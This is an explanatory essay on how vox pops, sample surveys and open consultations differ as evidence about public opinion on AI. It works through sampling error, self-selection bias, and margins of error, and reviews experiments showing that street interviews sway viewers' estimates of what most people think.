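# Vox Pops, Surveys and Public Input on AI: What Each Kind of Sample Can Show

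## Vox pops, surveys and consultations: what each one asks and of whom

A vox pop is a short interview with a member of the public, usually in the street, which a journalist edits into a news item. The name shortens the Latin *vox populi*, "voice of the people". Journalists use vox pops to show what people think about artificial intelligence. In a sample survey, researchers ask a selected group the same questions to estimate how opinion divides in a whole population. In an open consultation, a government or company invites anyone to comment on a proposal. News reports often present the results of all three as what "the public" thinks. Whether this is justified depends mostly on how the respondents were selected or chose to take part.

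*Opinion Balance in Vox Pop Television News* (Beckers, Walgrave and Van den Bulck, 2016) defines the person in a vox pop as an ordinary, apparently randomly chosen individual with no affiliation, expert knowledge or exclusive information. Such a person is replaceable. After a shop robbery, only an eyewitness can tell a reporter which way the robbers ran, but anyone on the pavement can supply the opinion that crime is rising. The selection is only apparently random because the reporter picks the street, the hour, the people to approach and the answers to broadcast. The street interviews about AI from September and October 2026 are a recent example of vox pops.

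*What is a Survey* (Scheuren 2004), a booklet for non-specialists, defines the term more strictly than everyday use does. Researchers must give every member of the population a measurable chance of selection, rather than picking people haphazardly or relying on volunteers. They must also ask all respondents the same questions in more or less the same way. The aim is to profile the population, not the individuals in the sample. The AP-NORC poll on AI of October 2026, which covered adults across the United States, is a survey in this sense.

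A consultation starts from a proposal. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes consultation in its *Guidelines for Citizen Participation Processes* (2022) as a two-way exchange on an issue the authority has already defined. The British government held one on copyright and AI. Companies and campaign groups can reply as well as private citizens, and those who reply are seldom a cross-section of the public. The OECD observes that people who take part in town-hall meetings and public consultations usually have something negative to say, because a general call for comments attracts complaints.

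### Three conclusions

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, the council proposes letting an AI system decide appeals against parking fines without any official looking at them. What could the council or a local reporter learn by asking people?

A vox pop can show that a view exists. Suppose a reporter asking about a town's AI system for parking appeals stops a carer outside the station who drives an elderly neighbour to hospital in borrowed cars. The neighbour has a valid disabled badge, but the carer expects the system to look up the number plate, find no badge and reject the appeal. This one interview establishes that somebody in the town objects to checking for badges by number plate, and why. How the reporter found the carer does not matter, provided that the carer lives in the town and is sincere, and that the editing has not changed the sense.

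More evidence is needed to conclude that a set of views includes every important objection in the town. *The Logic of Qualitative Survey Research and its Position in the Field* (Jansen, 2010) separates the study of diversity in a population from the study of distribution and describes a sampling method for studying diversity. The researcher interviews a few people, sorts their answers into categories, looks for people who fit none of them, and stops according to a rule, for instance after five interviews that add nothing relevant. Researchers call this stopping point saturation. Random sampling would also find the full range of views, but more slowly. A phone call to a carers' group would probably turn up the carer's objection the same afternoon. If 100 of the town's 10,000 adults share that objection, a random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of them (0.99 multiplied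 by itself 100 times), and the council would have to draw about 300 people to reduce that chance to 5%.

Vox pops often show only one side of an issue, although reporters are free to look for people who disagree. Beckers and colleagues took a random sample of Flemish television news items with vox pops from 2003 to 2013 and found 327 in which the interviewees gave opinions. In 73% of those items, every interviewee took the same side. Items with more interviewees were no better balanced. The researchers had no measure of Flemish public opinion on each subject, so some of the one-sided items may have reflected one-sided opinion, but a viewer cannot tell which.

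Headline writers usually want a conclusion about shares, such as "60% of the town is against the rule". For that kind of conclusion, the carer's objection counts as one answer among many, however good it is, and the council has to know how each person got into the sample.

### From 1,000 people to 10,000

The target population is the set of people a conclusion is about, here all 10,000 adults in the town. To reach them, the council needs a sampling frame, which is a list of the population's members or a procedure for finding them. We assume for now that the electoral register lists every adult in the town.

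In a probability sample, everyone in the frame has a known chance of selection above zero, though the chances need not be equal. Suppose the council wants to hear from plenty of young people and draws 500 of the 2,000 adults under 30 and 500 of the 8,000 others. Each young person had a one in four chance of selection and so represents four adults, while each older person had a one in sixteen chance and represents sixteen. If 60% of the young sample and 40% of the older one favour the rule, the raw total is 50% in favour. Weighting each answer by the number of adults it represents gives 44%, the right estimate for the town.

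The answers of 1,000 people can tell us about the 9,000 who weren't asked if the 1,000 are chosen at random. In the simplest method, a computer picks 1,000 names and every adult in the town has the same chance of being picked. If exactly half the town favours the rule, each name picked is as likely to belong to a supporter as to an opponent. The sample could still be lopsided, just as 1,000 coin tosses could give 600 heads, but far more of the possible samples are nearly even. A statistician can use the method of drawing alone to work out how often an error of any given size will occur, without guessing what the people left out think.

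In a non-probability sample, people's chances of selection are unknown, so generalizing from it again involves guesswork. Nobody can say, for example, what chance a nurse on night shifts had of meeting the reporter at the station. Cornesse, Blom and colleagues write that the design of the survey justifies confidence in a probability sample, whereas any inference from a non-probability sample depends entirely on a statistical model being right.

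Self-selection, where people decide for themselves whether to take part, is the commonest source of trouble. Kohler (2019), in *Possible Uses of Nonprobability Sampling for the Social Sciences*, gives a formula for the error it causes in an average:

bias = R × SD(Y) × SD(π) / π̄

Y is each person's opinion, which we can code as 1 for in favour and 0 for against. π is each person's chance of taking part, and π̄ is the average of π. SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much a quantity varies from person to person, and R is the correlation between Y and π.

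Suppose the council puts a poll on its website. The town is evenly split, but 7% of opponents answer and only 3% of supporters. That makes 350 answers against and 150 for, so the poll shows 30% support when true support is 50%. The formula gives the same error of −1 × 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.05 = −0.20, or 20 percentage points too low. Doubling everyone's chance of answering would double the sample without changing the error. R grows large when people take part in order to influence the result. Kohler cites an online survey on Sunday shopping in which a pastor had urged the congregation to take part, hoping to prevent a new law.

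Random samples have a similar problem with nonresponse, when selected people don't answer. Kohler's formula still applies, with the chance of answering once selected in place of the chance of taking part. If 52% of the selected opponents and 48% of the selected supporters answer, the gap is four percentage points, as on the website, but the average response rate is 50% instead of 5%, so the error shrinks to two points. Kohler concludes that a probability sample is generally the better choice for describing a varied population, "regardless of the amount of nonresponse". The formula does not fully support this, because if only 5% of the selected people answered and the four-point gap remained, the error would be 20 points again. Kohler's stronger evidence is a series of comparisons in which flawed probability samples came closer to the truth than non-probability ones.

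Pollsters commonly use quotas and weighting to correct an unrepresentative sample. With quotas, they set target numbers, so that the interviewer at the station has to find, say, 100 women over 60. The sample then resembles the town in age and sex, but the interviewer still chooses which women over 60 to stop, and those who never go near the station have no chance of being asked. Weighting adjusts the results after the answers are in. If people over 60 make up 30% of the town but 15% of the answers, each of their answers counts double. *A Journalist’s Guide to Understanding Polls & Surveys*, from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), notes that probability and non-probability surveys both have to rely on weighting. It works to the extent that the people over 60 who answered think like those who did not. On the council's website, where anger about the rule drove people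 of every age to answer, weighting by age would leave most of the 20-point error.

### The margin of error

For a simple random sample, the size of the likely chance error has a short formula. Code each answer as 1 or 0 again. If a share p of the population is in favour, one randomly drawn answer has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of p(1−p). The average of n such answers has a variance of p(1−p)/n, and its standard deviation is the square root of that. In a large sample the average falls within 1.96 standard deviations of the true share about 95% of the time, so

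margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

For n = 1,000 and p = 0.5, p(1−p)/n is 0.00025. Its square root is 0.0158, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. If the survey finds 50% in favour, the council can give a range of 46.9% to 53.1%. The 95% confidence level means that about 95 out of 100 surveys done this way would produce a range that contains the true share. The margin is widest at p = 0.5, and AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) says that pollsters typically report this maximum.

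The margin of error shrinks with the square root of n, so the council would have to ask four times as many people to halve it. Subgroups have wider margins than the whole sample, and the margin for 200 people within a sample of 1,000 is 6.9 points. A lead is also less certain than either of the two percentages it compares. If 48% support the rule and 44% oppose it, the lead is four points. The rule of thumb in Scheuren's booklet is to multiply the full sample's margin by 1.7, which gives a little over five points, so the council cannot be confident that supporters outnumber opponents.

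The size of the population hardly affects a survey's margin of error. Scheuren notes that a sample of 100 has almost the same margin in a population of 10,000 as in one of 10 million. In our town, a sample of 1,000 includes a tenth of the population, but even that only reduces the margin from 3.1 points to 2.9.

The formula covers only the error that comes from random selection, and there are three other sources of error. One is a sampling frame that leaves people out. Suppose the electoral register lists only 9,000 of the 10,000 adults, and 55% of those listed are in favour, compared with 20% of the 1,000 missing adults, many of them newcomers. True support is 51.5%, but surveys drawn from the register will average 55%, however large they are.

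Nonresponse can distort the result far more. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 selected people answer and 330 of them, or 55%, are in favour. The formula gives a margin of four points. If all 400 people who did not answer were against, support in the full sample would be 33%, and if all were in favour it would be 73%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey data cannot rule them out. Macmillan's *Nonsampling errors*, a chapter from a statistics textbook, warns that this bias "can easily overwhelm" the random error that a margin describes.

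The wording of a question also affects the answers. Scheuren cites an NBC/Wall Street Journal poll that asked in two ways about cutting the budget deficit. Support was 23% when the question named social security, Medicare, Medicaid and farm subsidies as the programmes to cut, and 61% when it used the phrase "government entitlements" instead. A council should likewise expect different answers to a question about "faster appeals" and one about "appeals with no human official".

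AAPOR concludes that no poll has a measurable overall margin of error, and that the usual margin does not apply to opt-in online polls. Some pollsters report a "credibility interval" for those polls instead, which has the same plus-or-minus form but rests on assumptions that may be hard to check.

### Why the people who write rules ask the public

The OECD's guidelines list many reasons for a public authority to involve citizens, three of which bear directly on rules for AI. Public input can reveal costs or effects on particular communities that officials had overlooked. It can build social support for a change and show beforehand where support is lacking. It can also make a hard choice more legitimate, because people have been able to follow and influence the decision.

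To find an overlooked problem, the council only needs to learn that it exists, so hearing from the carer at the station is more useful than 1,000 ticked boxes. A questionnaire with fixed answers might never have revealed the borrowed car, because it can only list problems that somebody has already thought of. To learn whether the town would accept the rule, the council needs to know what share of residents would accept it, which requires a probability sample or a very good argument for doing without one.

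Legitimacy is harder to define. A survey majority does little for a driver who loses an appeal and never had a chance to speak. The council would want to be able to say that people with every kind of stake in the rule had a way to be heard, which depends on the range of people it reached. An open consultation can help with that if people like the carer hear about it. But the council couldn't use it to claim that 70% of residents object just because 70% of the replies did.

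## Street interviews about AI, September and October 2026

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, asks city residents "one big question" every week, and on 7 October 2026 it asked about AI. For *What do you think of artificial intelligence?*, Weinstein (2026) took black-and-white portraits of six people and placed their answers underneath. Ariel S., from the Richmond district, thinks "we're gonna probably survive" and considers AI a revolutionary technology when people use it appropriately, but does not want to read AI-written books or see AI art everywhere. Jake H. recommends being nice to AI systems in prompts because, he says, they will be making decisions about us in a couple of years.

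Mission Local claimed little for these answers. Its one-line summary accurately describes them as the thoughts of "San Francisco residents" on the future of AI. The title in the browser tab, "We ask San Francisco", implies a broader sample, but readers can see from the six portraits how small the sample is.

Three weeks earlier, on 15 September, the French news agency AFP had published *'We unleashed the beast'* (2026), a round-up of interviews with people from eight countries. Its headline continues "the world's fears and hopes about AI". The German broadcaster DW then used the same interviews to open an article about who could restrain AI. The Bolivian newspaper El Día ran the round-up on 17 September under the same phrase in Spanish, *Soltamos a la bestia* (2026).

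The phrase comes from Maliyka Muhammad, a 46-year-old analyst in New York. Frida Awrohum, an architect in Rome, uses AI at work but still fears it "in private". A businessman in Shanghai worries that future generations will struggle to find jobs, and a 19-year-old in Chile thinks the technology is making people more stupid. A student in Indonesia wonders whether any human could answer as well as a chatbot. Diego Sermattei, an 18-year-old Italian, likes getting search results instantly. Konno Hazuki, who is 29 and Japanese, does not feel threatened by AI because it has no emotions and so cannot give customers everything a person can.

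DW writes that Muhammad's phrase sums up the mood of the moment and reflects a feeling that crosses borders, generations and ideologies. The interviews support the claim about borders, since they include worried people in New York, Rome, Shanghai and Chile. They are weaker evidence about generations, because the oldest person whose age DW gives is 46. DW does not mention anyone's politics, so the interviews offer no evidence about ideologies. The "mood" is a claim about what share of people feel this way, which interviews with seven people cannot establish. The claim may still be right about jobs. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reported that week on a 37-country survey by the Pew Research Center. But readers could not tell from the interviews whether the Shanghai businessman's worry was common or rare.

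### From the street to the page

Where the reporter stands matters most. KALW, a public radio station in San Francisco, has sent reporters out several times to ask people about AI. In June 2024, it interviewed people at a conference in the city, all of whom had travelled from outside the Bay Area (KALW, 2024). Pranay Chakilam, a recent graduate from Indianapolis, had used AI a lot for studying and for drafting papers and emails. Michael Martin, from College Station in Texas, thought that people had been using AI for years without calling it that. The interviewees were people who could afford the trip, or whose employers could, so their answers can't show what Bay Area residents think. In August 2026, *Question of the Bay* (Cao, 2026) asked how people feel when they encounter AI, and its photograph shows residents in Mission Dolores Park. A park is a better place than a conference to find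 locals, although people with a free afternoon are more likely to be there.

Even on an ordinary street, many passersby live elsewhere. Fox News interviewed people in Los Angeles and Austin about regulating AI, and quoted Carlos, who lives in Houston, and Joe, from San Antonio. A reporter who wants the views of a city's residents has to ask people where they live first.

The hour matters for the same reason. Between noon and two on a weekday, a reporter in a business district will meet office workers on their lunch break and many tourists. Warehouse workers are on the edge of town, and bar staff have not started work yet. If the question is whether AI threatens jobs, the hour partly determines which jobs the answers are about.

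Reporters approach only some of the people who pass. Someone strolling is easier to stop than someone running for a bus, and a reporter who speaks only English will get few answers from people who don't speak it. Reporters with a deadline also have a reason to pick people who look talkative. They may do all this without intending to. Interviewers for the British exit poll, by contrast, have to stop voters at a fixed interval as they leave the polling station, so they don't choose whom to approach.

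Then the person has to agree to be interviewed. Mission Local shows each person's face and gives their first name, an initial and their neighbourhood, which is enough for a colleague to recognise them. An employee of an AI company may need permission to talk to a journalist, and a person who secretly uses a chatbot to do their job has an obvious reason to decline. San Francisco probably has more of both groups than most cities. Their views would be useful to anyone writing rules for AI, but on-camera interviews are likely to miss them.

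Some outlets rely on readers who volunteer their views. Axios' *San Francisco readers share mixed feelings on generative AI* (2026) presents readers' answers to a request for their thoughts and calls public opinion on AI "fractured". The answers show that Axios readers disagree, but people with no strong feelings about AI had little reason to write, so the answers would look divided even if most readers were indifferent.

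Editing comes last, and it can happen more than once. DW's article quotes seven people, all apparently from AFP's series, who represent only six of the eight countries. DW put the five worried people first and the two unworried ones after a sentence noting that not everyone sees a threat. The five-to-two split describes only the quotations that DW kept.

### Balance and labels

The BBC has long told its journalists that vox pops can illustrate a debate but cannot measure opinion. It takes the same view of straw polls, in which a programme invites its audience to vote by phone or online. It also expects editors to show a range of views where opinion is divided. This rule is a sensible way to show what people disagree about, but it means the mix of interviews doesn't indicate how common each view is. An editor who always runs three interviews in favour and three against will show an even split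 even in a town where 90% are in favour.

Flemish television news mostly erred in the other direction. Beckers and colleagues found that 73% of items were unanimous. If a share p of the public is on one side, three people chosen at random will all agree with probability p³ + (1−p)³. This is 25% for an evenly divided public and reaches 73% only when the public is split 90 to 10, and few controversial subjects divide people that unevenly.

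The number of interviewees is more informative, because items with more interviewees were no more balanced than those with fewer, as they should have been if people were chosen at random. If the public is split 90 to 10, three randomly chosen people all agree 73% of the time, but six all agree only 53% of the time. Reporters may have interviewed more people on subjects where nearly everyone agreed. More probably, reporters or editors were choosing answers to fit a story, in which case adding interviewees would not make an item more balanced.

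Putting a poll figure beside the interviews does not necessarily help either. Fox News asked passers-by whether it is important for the government to regulate AI. Carlos wanted AI regulated as fully as drugs, while Joe thought that less regulation is better in all respects. The poll shown next to their answers covered a different question, whether the government could regulate AI properly, and nearly 60% of registered voters had little or no confidence that it could. A voter can agree with Carlos that regulation is important and still doubt that the government will do it well, so the poll does not measure how many people side with Joe.

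### Reasons that no questionnaire listed

The case for street interviews is that people volunteer details a questionnaire might miss. Two days after its conference interviews, KALW (2024) quoted Fred Palmer, a San Franciscan who uses ChatGPT every day to check whether the wording of an email or a text to a friend might offend before he sends it. A questionnaire might have recorded only that Palmer uses AI for "writing", and missed that this includes messages to friends and that he trusts a chatbot to judge what other people will find rude. Anyone drafting rules on how chatbots should give social advice would want to know that such users exist.

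Interviews can also show what an opinion depends on. A survey about jobs would count Konno Hazuki as "not worried", along with people who have never thought about the subject. But Konno is confident because of a belief that customers want emotion from the people who serve them, and might start to worry if customers turned out to be happy with chatbots. The Indonesian student already doubts that a human could answer as well as a chatbot. A pollster who read both interviews could ask a national sample a better question, such as whether they would choose a human adviser over a chatbot that gave equally good answers.

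Another advantage of open questions is that they let people set their own conditions. Asked to choose between "good" and "bad", someone with Ariel S.'s views would have to leave out either the revolutionary technology or the unwanted art. But answers to open questions are hard to compare. Ariel talked about books and art, while Jake H. talked about the power of future systems. Advice like Jake's can also be a joke, a precaution or a bit of both, and a reporter has to ask a follow-up question to find out.

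### Looking for different views on purpose

Reporters who want a range of views can seek it out. *Humans in the age of AI* (Bensen, 2026) describes how the Mountain View Voice, a local paper in Silicon Valley, tried to capture as many different views as it could, "from techno-optimists to doomers". With the photojournalist Mark Tuschman, the paper interviewed 20 local people, including students, physicians, a restaurant owner, a mathematician, a venture capitalist and a rabbi, who would rarely turn up among 20 people stopped at random.

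Social scientists call it purposive sampling when they choose people because they are likely to differ in some way that matters to the question. They add to the newspaper's approach a procedure that others can check, such as Jansen's search for exceptions until saturation. The occupations Bensen lists include no drivers, cleaners or call-centre workers, a gap that a researcher following Jansen's procedure would notice and try to fill.

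The stopping rule is weak without the search for exceptions. A researcher who interviews people at random and stops after five in a row say nothing new will often stop too early, because a view held by 5% of the population will be absent from five random interviews 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If five people chosen because they might disagree say nothing new, that is much better evidence that little is missing.

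Bensen reports that the participants had nuanced views about AI. Residents of Mountain View in general may too, but people who agree to a long conversation and a portrait have probably thought about the subject more than their neighbours. Purposive sampling widens the range of views, but it doesn't make the participants representative of the town.

### Six interviews, if chance had chosen them

Suppose, generously, that Weinstein had picked six San Franciscans at random and that all six had answered. If 20% of the city holds a certain view, each person picked has an 80% chance of not holding it. The chance that none of the six holds it is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so the chance that at least one does is 74%. The same calculation gives the other figures below.

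| Share of the city holding the view | Chance that six random people include a holder | Random people needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 5 |
| 20% | 74% | 14 |
| 10% | 47% | 29 |
| 5% | 26% | 59 |
| 1% | 6% | 299 |

So six random interviews would be a fair way to hear common opinions but not rare ones. Even 59 interviews could miss some views. If ten separate views are each held by 5% of the city, interviewing 59 people gives a 95% chance of hearing any particular one but only about a 60% chance of hearing all ten. A 95% chance of hearing all ten takes a little over 100 interviews.

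Six interviews give a much less precise estimate of a share. Suppose three of the six people agree with a statement. The usual margin-of-error formula is an approximation for large samples, so for six people statisticians prefer an exact method, which finds the range of true shares that could plausibly have produced the result. If 12% of the city agreed, three or more of the six would agree about 2.5% of the time, and if 88% agreed, three or fewer would agree equally often. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 12% to 88%, which includes both a small minority and a large majority.

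A unanimous result is more informative. If all six people agree, the exact interval runs from 54% to 100%, and a reader could reasonably conclude that most of the city agrees too, but only if the six were chosen at random.

### Why real street interviews do worse

Suppose the view that 20% of the city holds is most common among people who work long shifts. As a rough estimate, say that those who hold it are half as likely as others to be in the park that afternoon, and half as likely to stop and talk if they are. For every 80 other people the reporter could interview, there are then only five who hold the view instead of 20. They make up 6% of possible interviewees (5 in 85), and the chance that six interviews include at least one of them falls from 74% to 30%.

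People also tend to visit parks with others. If the six interviewees are three couples, and each couple thinks alike, the reporter has in effect done three interviews. The chance of hearing a view held by 20% of people is then 49%, even if the couples were chosen at random.

Editing can help street interviews show the range of views while distorting how common each view is. A reporter who interviews 12 random people and publishes six of the interviews, keeping every distinct view, has a 93% chance of including a view held by 20% of the population. That is a higher chance than six unedited interviews would give. But a view expressed by only one of the 12 people would then appear in one of the six published interviews, which doubles its share.

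Interviewing more people does not make up for a badly chosen place. KALW could have interviewed 1,000 visitors at the 2024 conference without learning what any Bay Area resident thought. The October 2026 AP-NORC poll was a better source than street interviews for the share of Americans who were worried about AI.

Reporters could make their interviews easier to judge, with almost no extra work, by stating where and when they stood, how many people they approached, how many refused and how many answers they cut. A reader who learned that six portraits came from 40 attempts outside one café would have a good idea of whose views were missing, but would still not know what people in San Francisco think overall.

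## Experiments on what audiences conclude from street interviews

Viewers may take street interviews as a guide to what most people think, even if the reporter makes no such claim. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested this by showing groups of people the same news story with different interviews in it. If researchers assign the versions at random, the groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a large difference in their later answers must come from the interviews. This comparison works even if the participants aren't a random sample of the population, although other people might react more or less strongly.

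Most of this research starts from exemplification theory, which Zillmann and Brosius set out in a 2000 book. An exemplar is a single case, such as one passer-by's opinion, that a journalist uses to illustrate something wider. A base rate is general information about the whole group, such as a poll figure. According to the theory, people judge how common a view is more from vivid exemplars than from base rates because they rely on two mental shortcuts. They treat a small group that looks typical as a fair sample of the population (the representativeness heuristic). They also give more weight to whatever comes easily to mind (the availability heuristic), and a face and a voice are easier to remember than a percentage.

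Some of this is reasonable. Suppose a viewer thinks every level of support in a town, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely. If four randomly chosen residents are all in favour, the viewer's best estimate of support should rise from 50% to 83%. The mistake is to assume that the people in a street interview were also chosen at random, when a reporter and an editor chose them.

### Early experiments

*What Vox Pops Say and How That Matters* (Beckers, 2019) describes a study by Zillmann, Perkins and Sundar (1992) as probably the first such experiment. Participants read an article about a diet, which stated that a third of dieters regained weight. In one version, all the dieters in the examples had regained weight; in the others, half or a third had. Readers forgot the stated figure and relied more on the examples.

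Brosius and Bathelt (1994) did the same with opinions, in print and on radio. Ross and Dumitrescu summarise the results in *'Vox Twitterati'*. Participants estimated public support for a proposal to be higher when three interviewees supported it and one opposed it than when the ratio was reversed. The presenter's description of how opinion divided, in words such as "a large majority", affected the estimates less than the mix of interviews did.

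*Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* (1996) compared an article that described only failing farms with one that described failing and successful farms in their true proportions. Readers of the one-sided article made the least accurate estimates of how many farms were failing, even though they also had correct general information, and the difference remained one or two weeks later. Daschmann (2000) put poll results next to quotations from voters in newspaper articles about a German election. Readers' estimates of party support followed the quotations much more closely than the polls.

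### A television experiment in Flanders

Beckers tested whether the way interviewees express themselves and the way the reporter introduces them also matter. Beckers made 12 versions of a one-minute news item, using the real anchor and layout of the Flemish public broadcaster Eén. The anchor explained that budget cuts were forcing the Flemish government to choose between regional roads and "bicycle highways" (direct cycle routes between big cities). Two men and two women of different ages then spoke in the street.

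All four interviewees took the same side, for cyclists in half the versions and for roads in the other half. They gave explicit opinions in half the versions, such as "As far as I am concerned, cyclists come first," and only described experiences in the others, such as falling off a bike because of a pothole. Depending on the version, the voice-over introduced them with a disclaimer, with a generalization ("For the Flemings it is really clear") or not at all.

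In January 2017, Beckers emailed a panel of 7,468 unpaid Flemish volunteers. Of these, 2,175 watched a whole clip and answered the main questions, about 180 per version. Their average age was 54, 71% were men, and 74% had a higher education. They rated their own preference on a scale from 1 (strongly for bicycle highways) to 7 (strongly for roads), then rated what they thought most Flemings preferred on the same scale, a measure researchers call perceived public opinion.

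Perceived public opinion averaged 4.04 among people who saw the pro-bicycle interviews and 4.98 among those who saw the pro-road ones. The gap of 0.94 points is about 0.65 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for a one-minute clip, and the interviewees' side accounted for just under 10% of the variation in answers. Participants' own opinions differed less, averaging 2.74 and 3.26. That gap of 0.52 points is about 0.28 standard deviations, and the interviewees' side accounted for 2.4% of the variation.

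Explicit opinions had more influence than personal experiences:

| Question | What the interviewees gave | Average after pro-bicycle interviews | Average after pro-road interviews | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do most Flemings prefer? | Opinions | 3.90 | 5.07 | 1.17 |
| What do most Flemings prefer? | Experiences | 4.18 | 4.90 | 0.72 |
| What do you prefer? | Opinions | 2.68 | 3.36 | 0.68 |
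| What do you prefer? | Experiences | 2.80 | 3.16 | 0.36 |

This result is hard to explain by vividness alone. A fall from a bike is surely more vivid than a sentence about spending priorities, yet it influenced viewers less. Viewers seem to have treated the interviews partly as information about what people want, and an explicit opinion provides more of that information.

After four cyclists in a row had made their case, viewers' average answer was 4.04, almost exactly the middle of the scale, which means they thought the public was evenly divided. The interviews did not completely replace what viewers already believed. Beckers had no version without interviews, so the experiment can't show whether the cyclists or the drivers moved viewers further from their starting point.

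Ross and Dumitrescu did include such a version when they tested tweets in online news articles in England. Their articles, about a road near Norwich and the integration of health and social care, gave both sides similar space. Some readers also saw five tweets, four of them on the same side. The tweets only repeated points from the article, but they still changed readers' estimates of public opinion and, indirectly, readers' own opinions.

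### Citizens, experts and politicians

The Flemish researchers Lefevere, De Swert and Walgrave had already used a similar road story in *Effects of Popular Exemplars in Television News* (2011). In their fake news item, the municipality of Kontich chose to rebuild its motorway exits and delay its bike paths. Viewers then saw either three local people, one university researcher or one local politician argue for bike paths or for roads. The 1,670 participants rated their own opinion from 1 (strongly for highways) to 5 (strongly for bike paths). The margins below are calculated from the study's published confidence intervals.

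| Who spoke | Average after pro-bicycle version | Average after pro-road version | Gap, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three local people | 3.81 | 3.38 | 0.43 ± 0.23 |
| One researcher | 3.88 | 3.61 | 0.27 ± 0.23 |
| One politician | 3.63 | 3.72 | −0.09 ± 0.23 |

Local people clearly had more influence than the politician, who had no measurable effect. Lefevere and colleagues also conclude that ordinary people have significantly more impact than experts, but their figures do not establish this. The gaps for local people and the expert differ by 0.17 points, with a margin of error of about 0.32. When they accounted for participants' views a month earlier, the gaps grew to 0.48 and 0.36, still too close to show a difference. The comparison also favoured the local people, because there were three of them and only one researcher. Lefevere and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that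 television news rarely interviews three experts or a single passer-by.

The researcher in the clip presented a survey in which a large majority preferred bike paths or, in the other version, roads. So the experiment also suggests that survey results can change opinions when a person on screen explains them. Participants' earlier opinions still predicted their answers far better than anything in the clip did.

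### When a poll contradicts the interviews

More recent research has found that polls have more influence than the early experiments suggested. *Vox pops vs. poll results* (2022) reports an experiment, conducted in two countries and on two political issues, that paired street interviews with polls that either agreed or conflicted with them. Both the interviews and the polls affected what participants thought the public wanted, but the polls had more influence, even when the interviews contradicted them.

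The reason this result differs from the earlier ones is unclear. Brosius and Bathelt's presenter described majorities in words, which are easier to overlook than a number, but Daschmann's readers had real poll figures and were still swayed by the quotations. The topic, the country and the way a journalist presents the poll may all matter, so the claim that audiences always ignore statistics is too strong.

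Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, also show mixed results. Bigsby and Bigman found that messages with exemplars were more persuasive than messages without them or with base rates. The average effect was a modest 0.26 across 26 results and 5,480 participants, and it concerns persuasion rather than estimates of public opinion. Exemplars generally seem to affect such estimates more than they affect people's own opinions, although the average effect becomes less certain once statisticians allow for several results coming from the same experiment.

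*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that anecdotes persuade people more than statistics when emotional engagement is high, as with a serious threat to their own health, and that statistics are more persuasive when the threat is mild, has nothing to do with health or affects other people. In coverage of AI, an interview with a translator who has lost all their clients may worry another translator more than any employment figure, while a story about labels on AI-generated images probably leaves most viewers calm enough to take a poll into account.

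### Disclaimers and a better mix

Broadcasters have tried to prevent false impressions through careful wording. Beckers cites BBC guidance that reporters should introduce interviews as what "some passing Mancunians" thought, not what the people of Manchester think. DW's 2013 manual for radio journalists also warns against presenting vox pops as representative.

In Beckers's experiment, a disclaimer describing the interviews as "a non-representative survey" of "a few random Flemings" made no significant difference. Viewers who heard it were influenced by the interviewees about as much as viewers who heard the sweeping introduction or none at all. They probably noticed the disclaimer, because in a pilot test with other participants, 76% of those who saw that version recognised that the reporter had called the interviewees unrepresentative.

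Beckers calls this a really strong disclaimer, which seems an overstatement. It was one sentence long, and anyone who took "random" literally had a good reason to generalize from the interviews. Beckers accepts that the word may have confused people. The experiment would have detected a disclaimer that removed most of the 0.94-point effect, but probably not one that removed a fifth of it, because chance alone could easily change the difference between the disclaimer and no-introduction groups by 0.3 points.

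Audiences make little use of information about method in polls too. In *What Influences Trust in Survey Results?*, 3,313 people each read four descriptions of surveys with varying details about how researchers had carried them out. These details had only a minor effect on trust in the results compared with the readers' own characteristics. Many readers might also ignore a note on how a reporter found the interviewees.

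Changing the mix of interviews looks more promising. In the 1996 farm experiment, readers who saw failing and successful farms in their true proportions made the most accurate estimates. Lefevere and colleagues recommend that journalists match their interviews to the real division of opinion, or use fewer interviews when they don't know that division. *Qualitative Quotes* (Gaskins, Barabas and Jerit, 2020) describes how journalists at national newspapers sometimes interview people who took part in a poll. If 75% of respondents were worried about AI, an editor could match that division by quoting three who were worried and one who was not.

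Many editors would call a one-to-one mix of views balanced. *Diverse news, diverse perceptions?* (Beckers, 2025) tested the effect of quoting one side or both on 987 Flemish adults, using written articles about parcel delivery charges and asylum centres. The quotations came from an expert, a representative of a campaign or consumer group, or both, not from members of the public, so the results are only indirect evidence about street interviews. On a scale from 1 (against) to 7 (in favour), support averaged 3.72 after quotations in favour, 3.12 after quotations against, 3.53 after quotations on both sides and 3.54 after an article with no quotations. The mix of viewpoints accounted for only about 1% of the variation in opinion.

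Quoting both sides therefore did not change average opinion, but it may have widened the gap between left- and right-leaning readers. Right-leaning readers were more opposed to both proposals whatever they read, and the gap was largest among those who had read both sides. Beckers concludes that people mainly considered the views that matched their own. The evidence for this is thin, because the effect was very small and only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050). The experiment did not ask what readers thought the public wanted, so quoting both sides could still help them judge that.

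### From viewers to officials

All these experiments tested news audiences on topics such as roads, farms, elections and asylum, not AI. We can infer fairly safely that street interviews about AI have similar effects, because the effect has appeared on many different subjects. It is a much bigger step to conclude that they influence the officials who write AI rules.

Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023) found that politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland believed the public was more conservative than it was. Broockman and Skovron (2018) had found the same in the United States. Street interviews are unlikely to explain an error that runs in the same direction in five countries, unless the interviews lean conservative in all of them.

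Politicians' beliefs about the public affect their decisions. In an experiment reported in *How Public Opinion Information Changes Politicians' Opinions and Behavior* (Sevenans, 2021), Belgian members of parliament adapted their own opinions when they learned what the public thought. A councillor in the town with the AI parking appeals might see four angry drivers on the evening news and conclude that most residents oppose the system. Sevenans's result suggests that the councillor might then turn against it too, but the experiment did not test whether seeing four drivers would convince a councillor of what most residents think.

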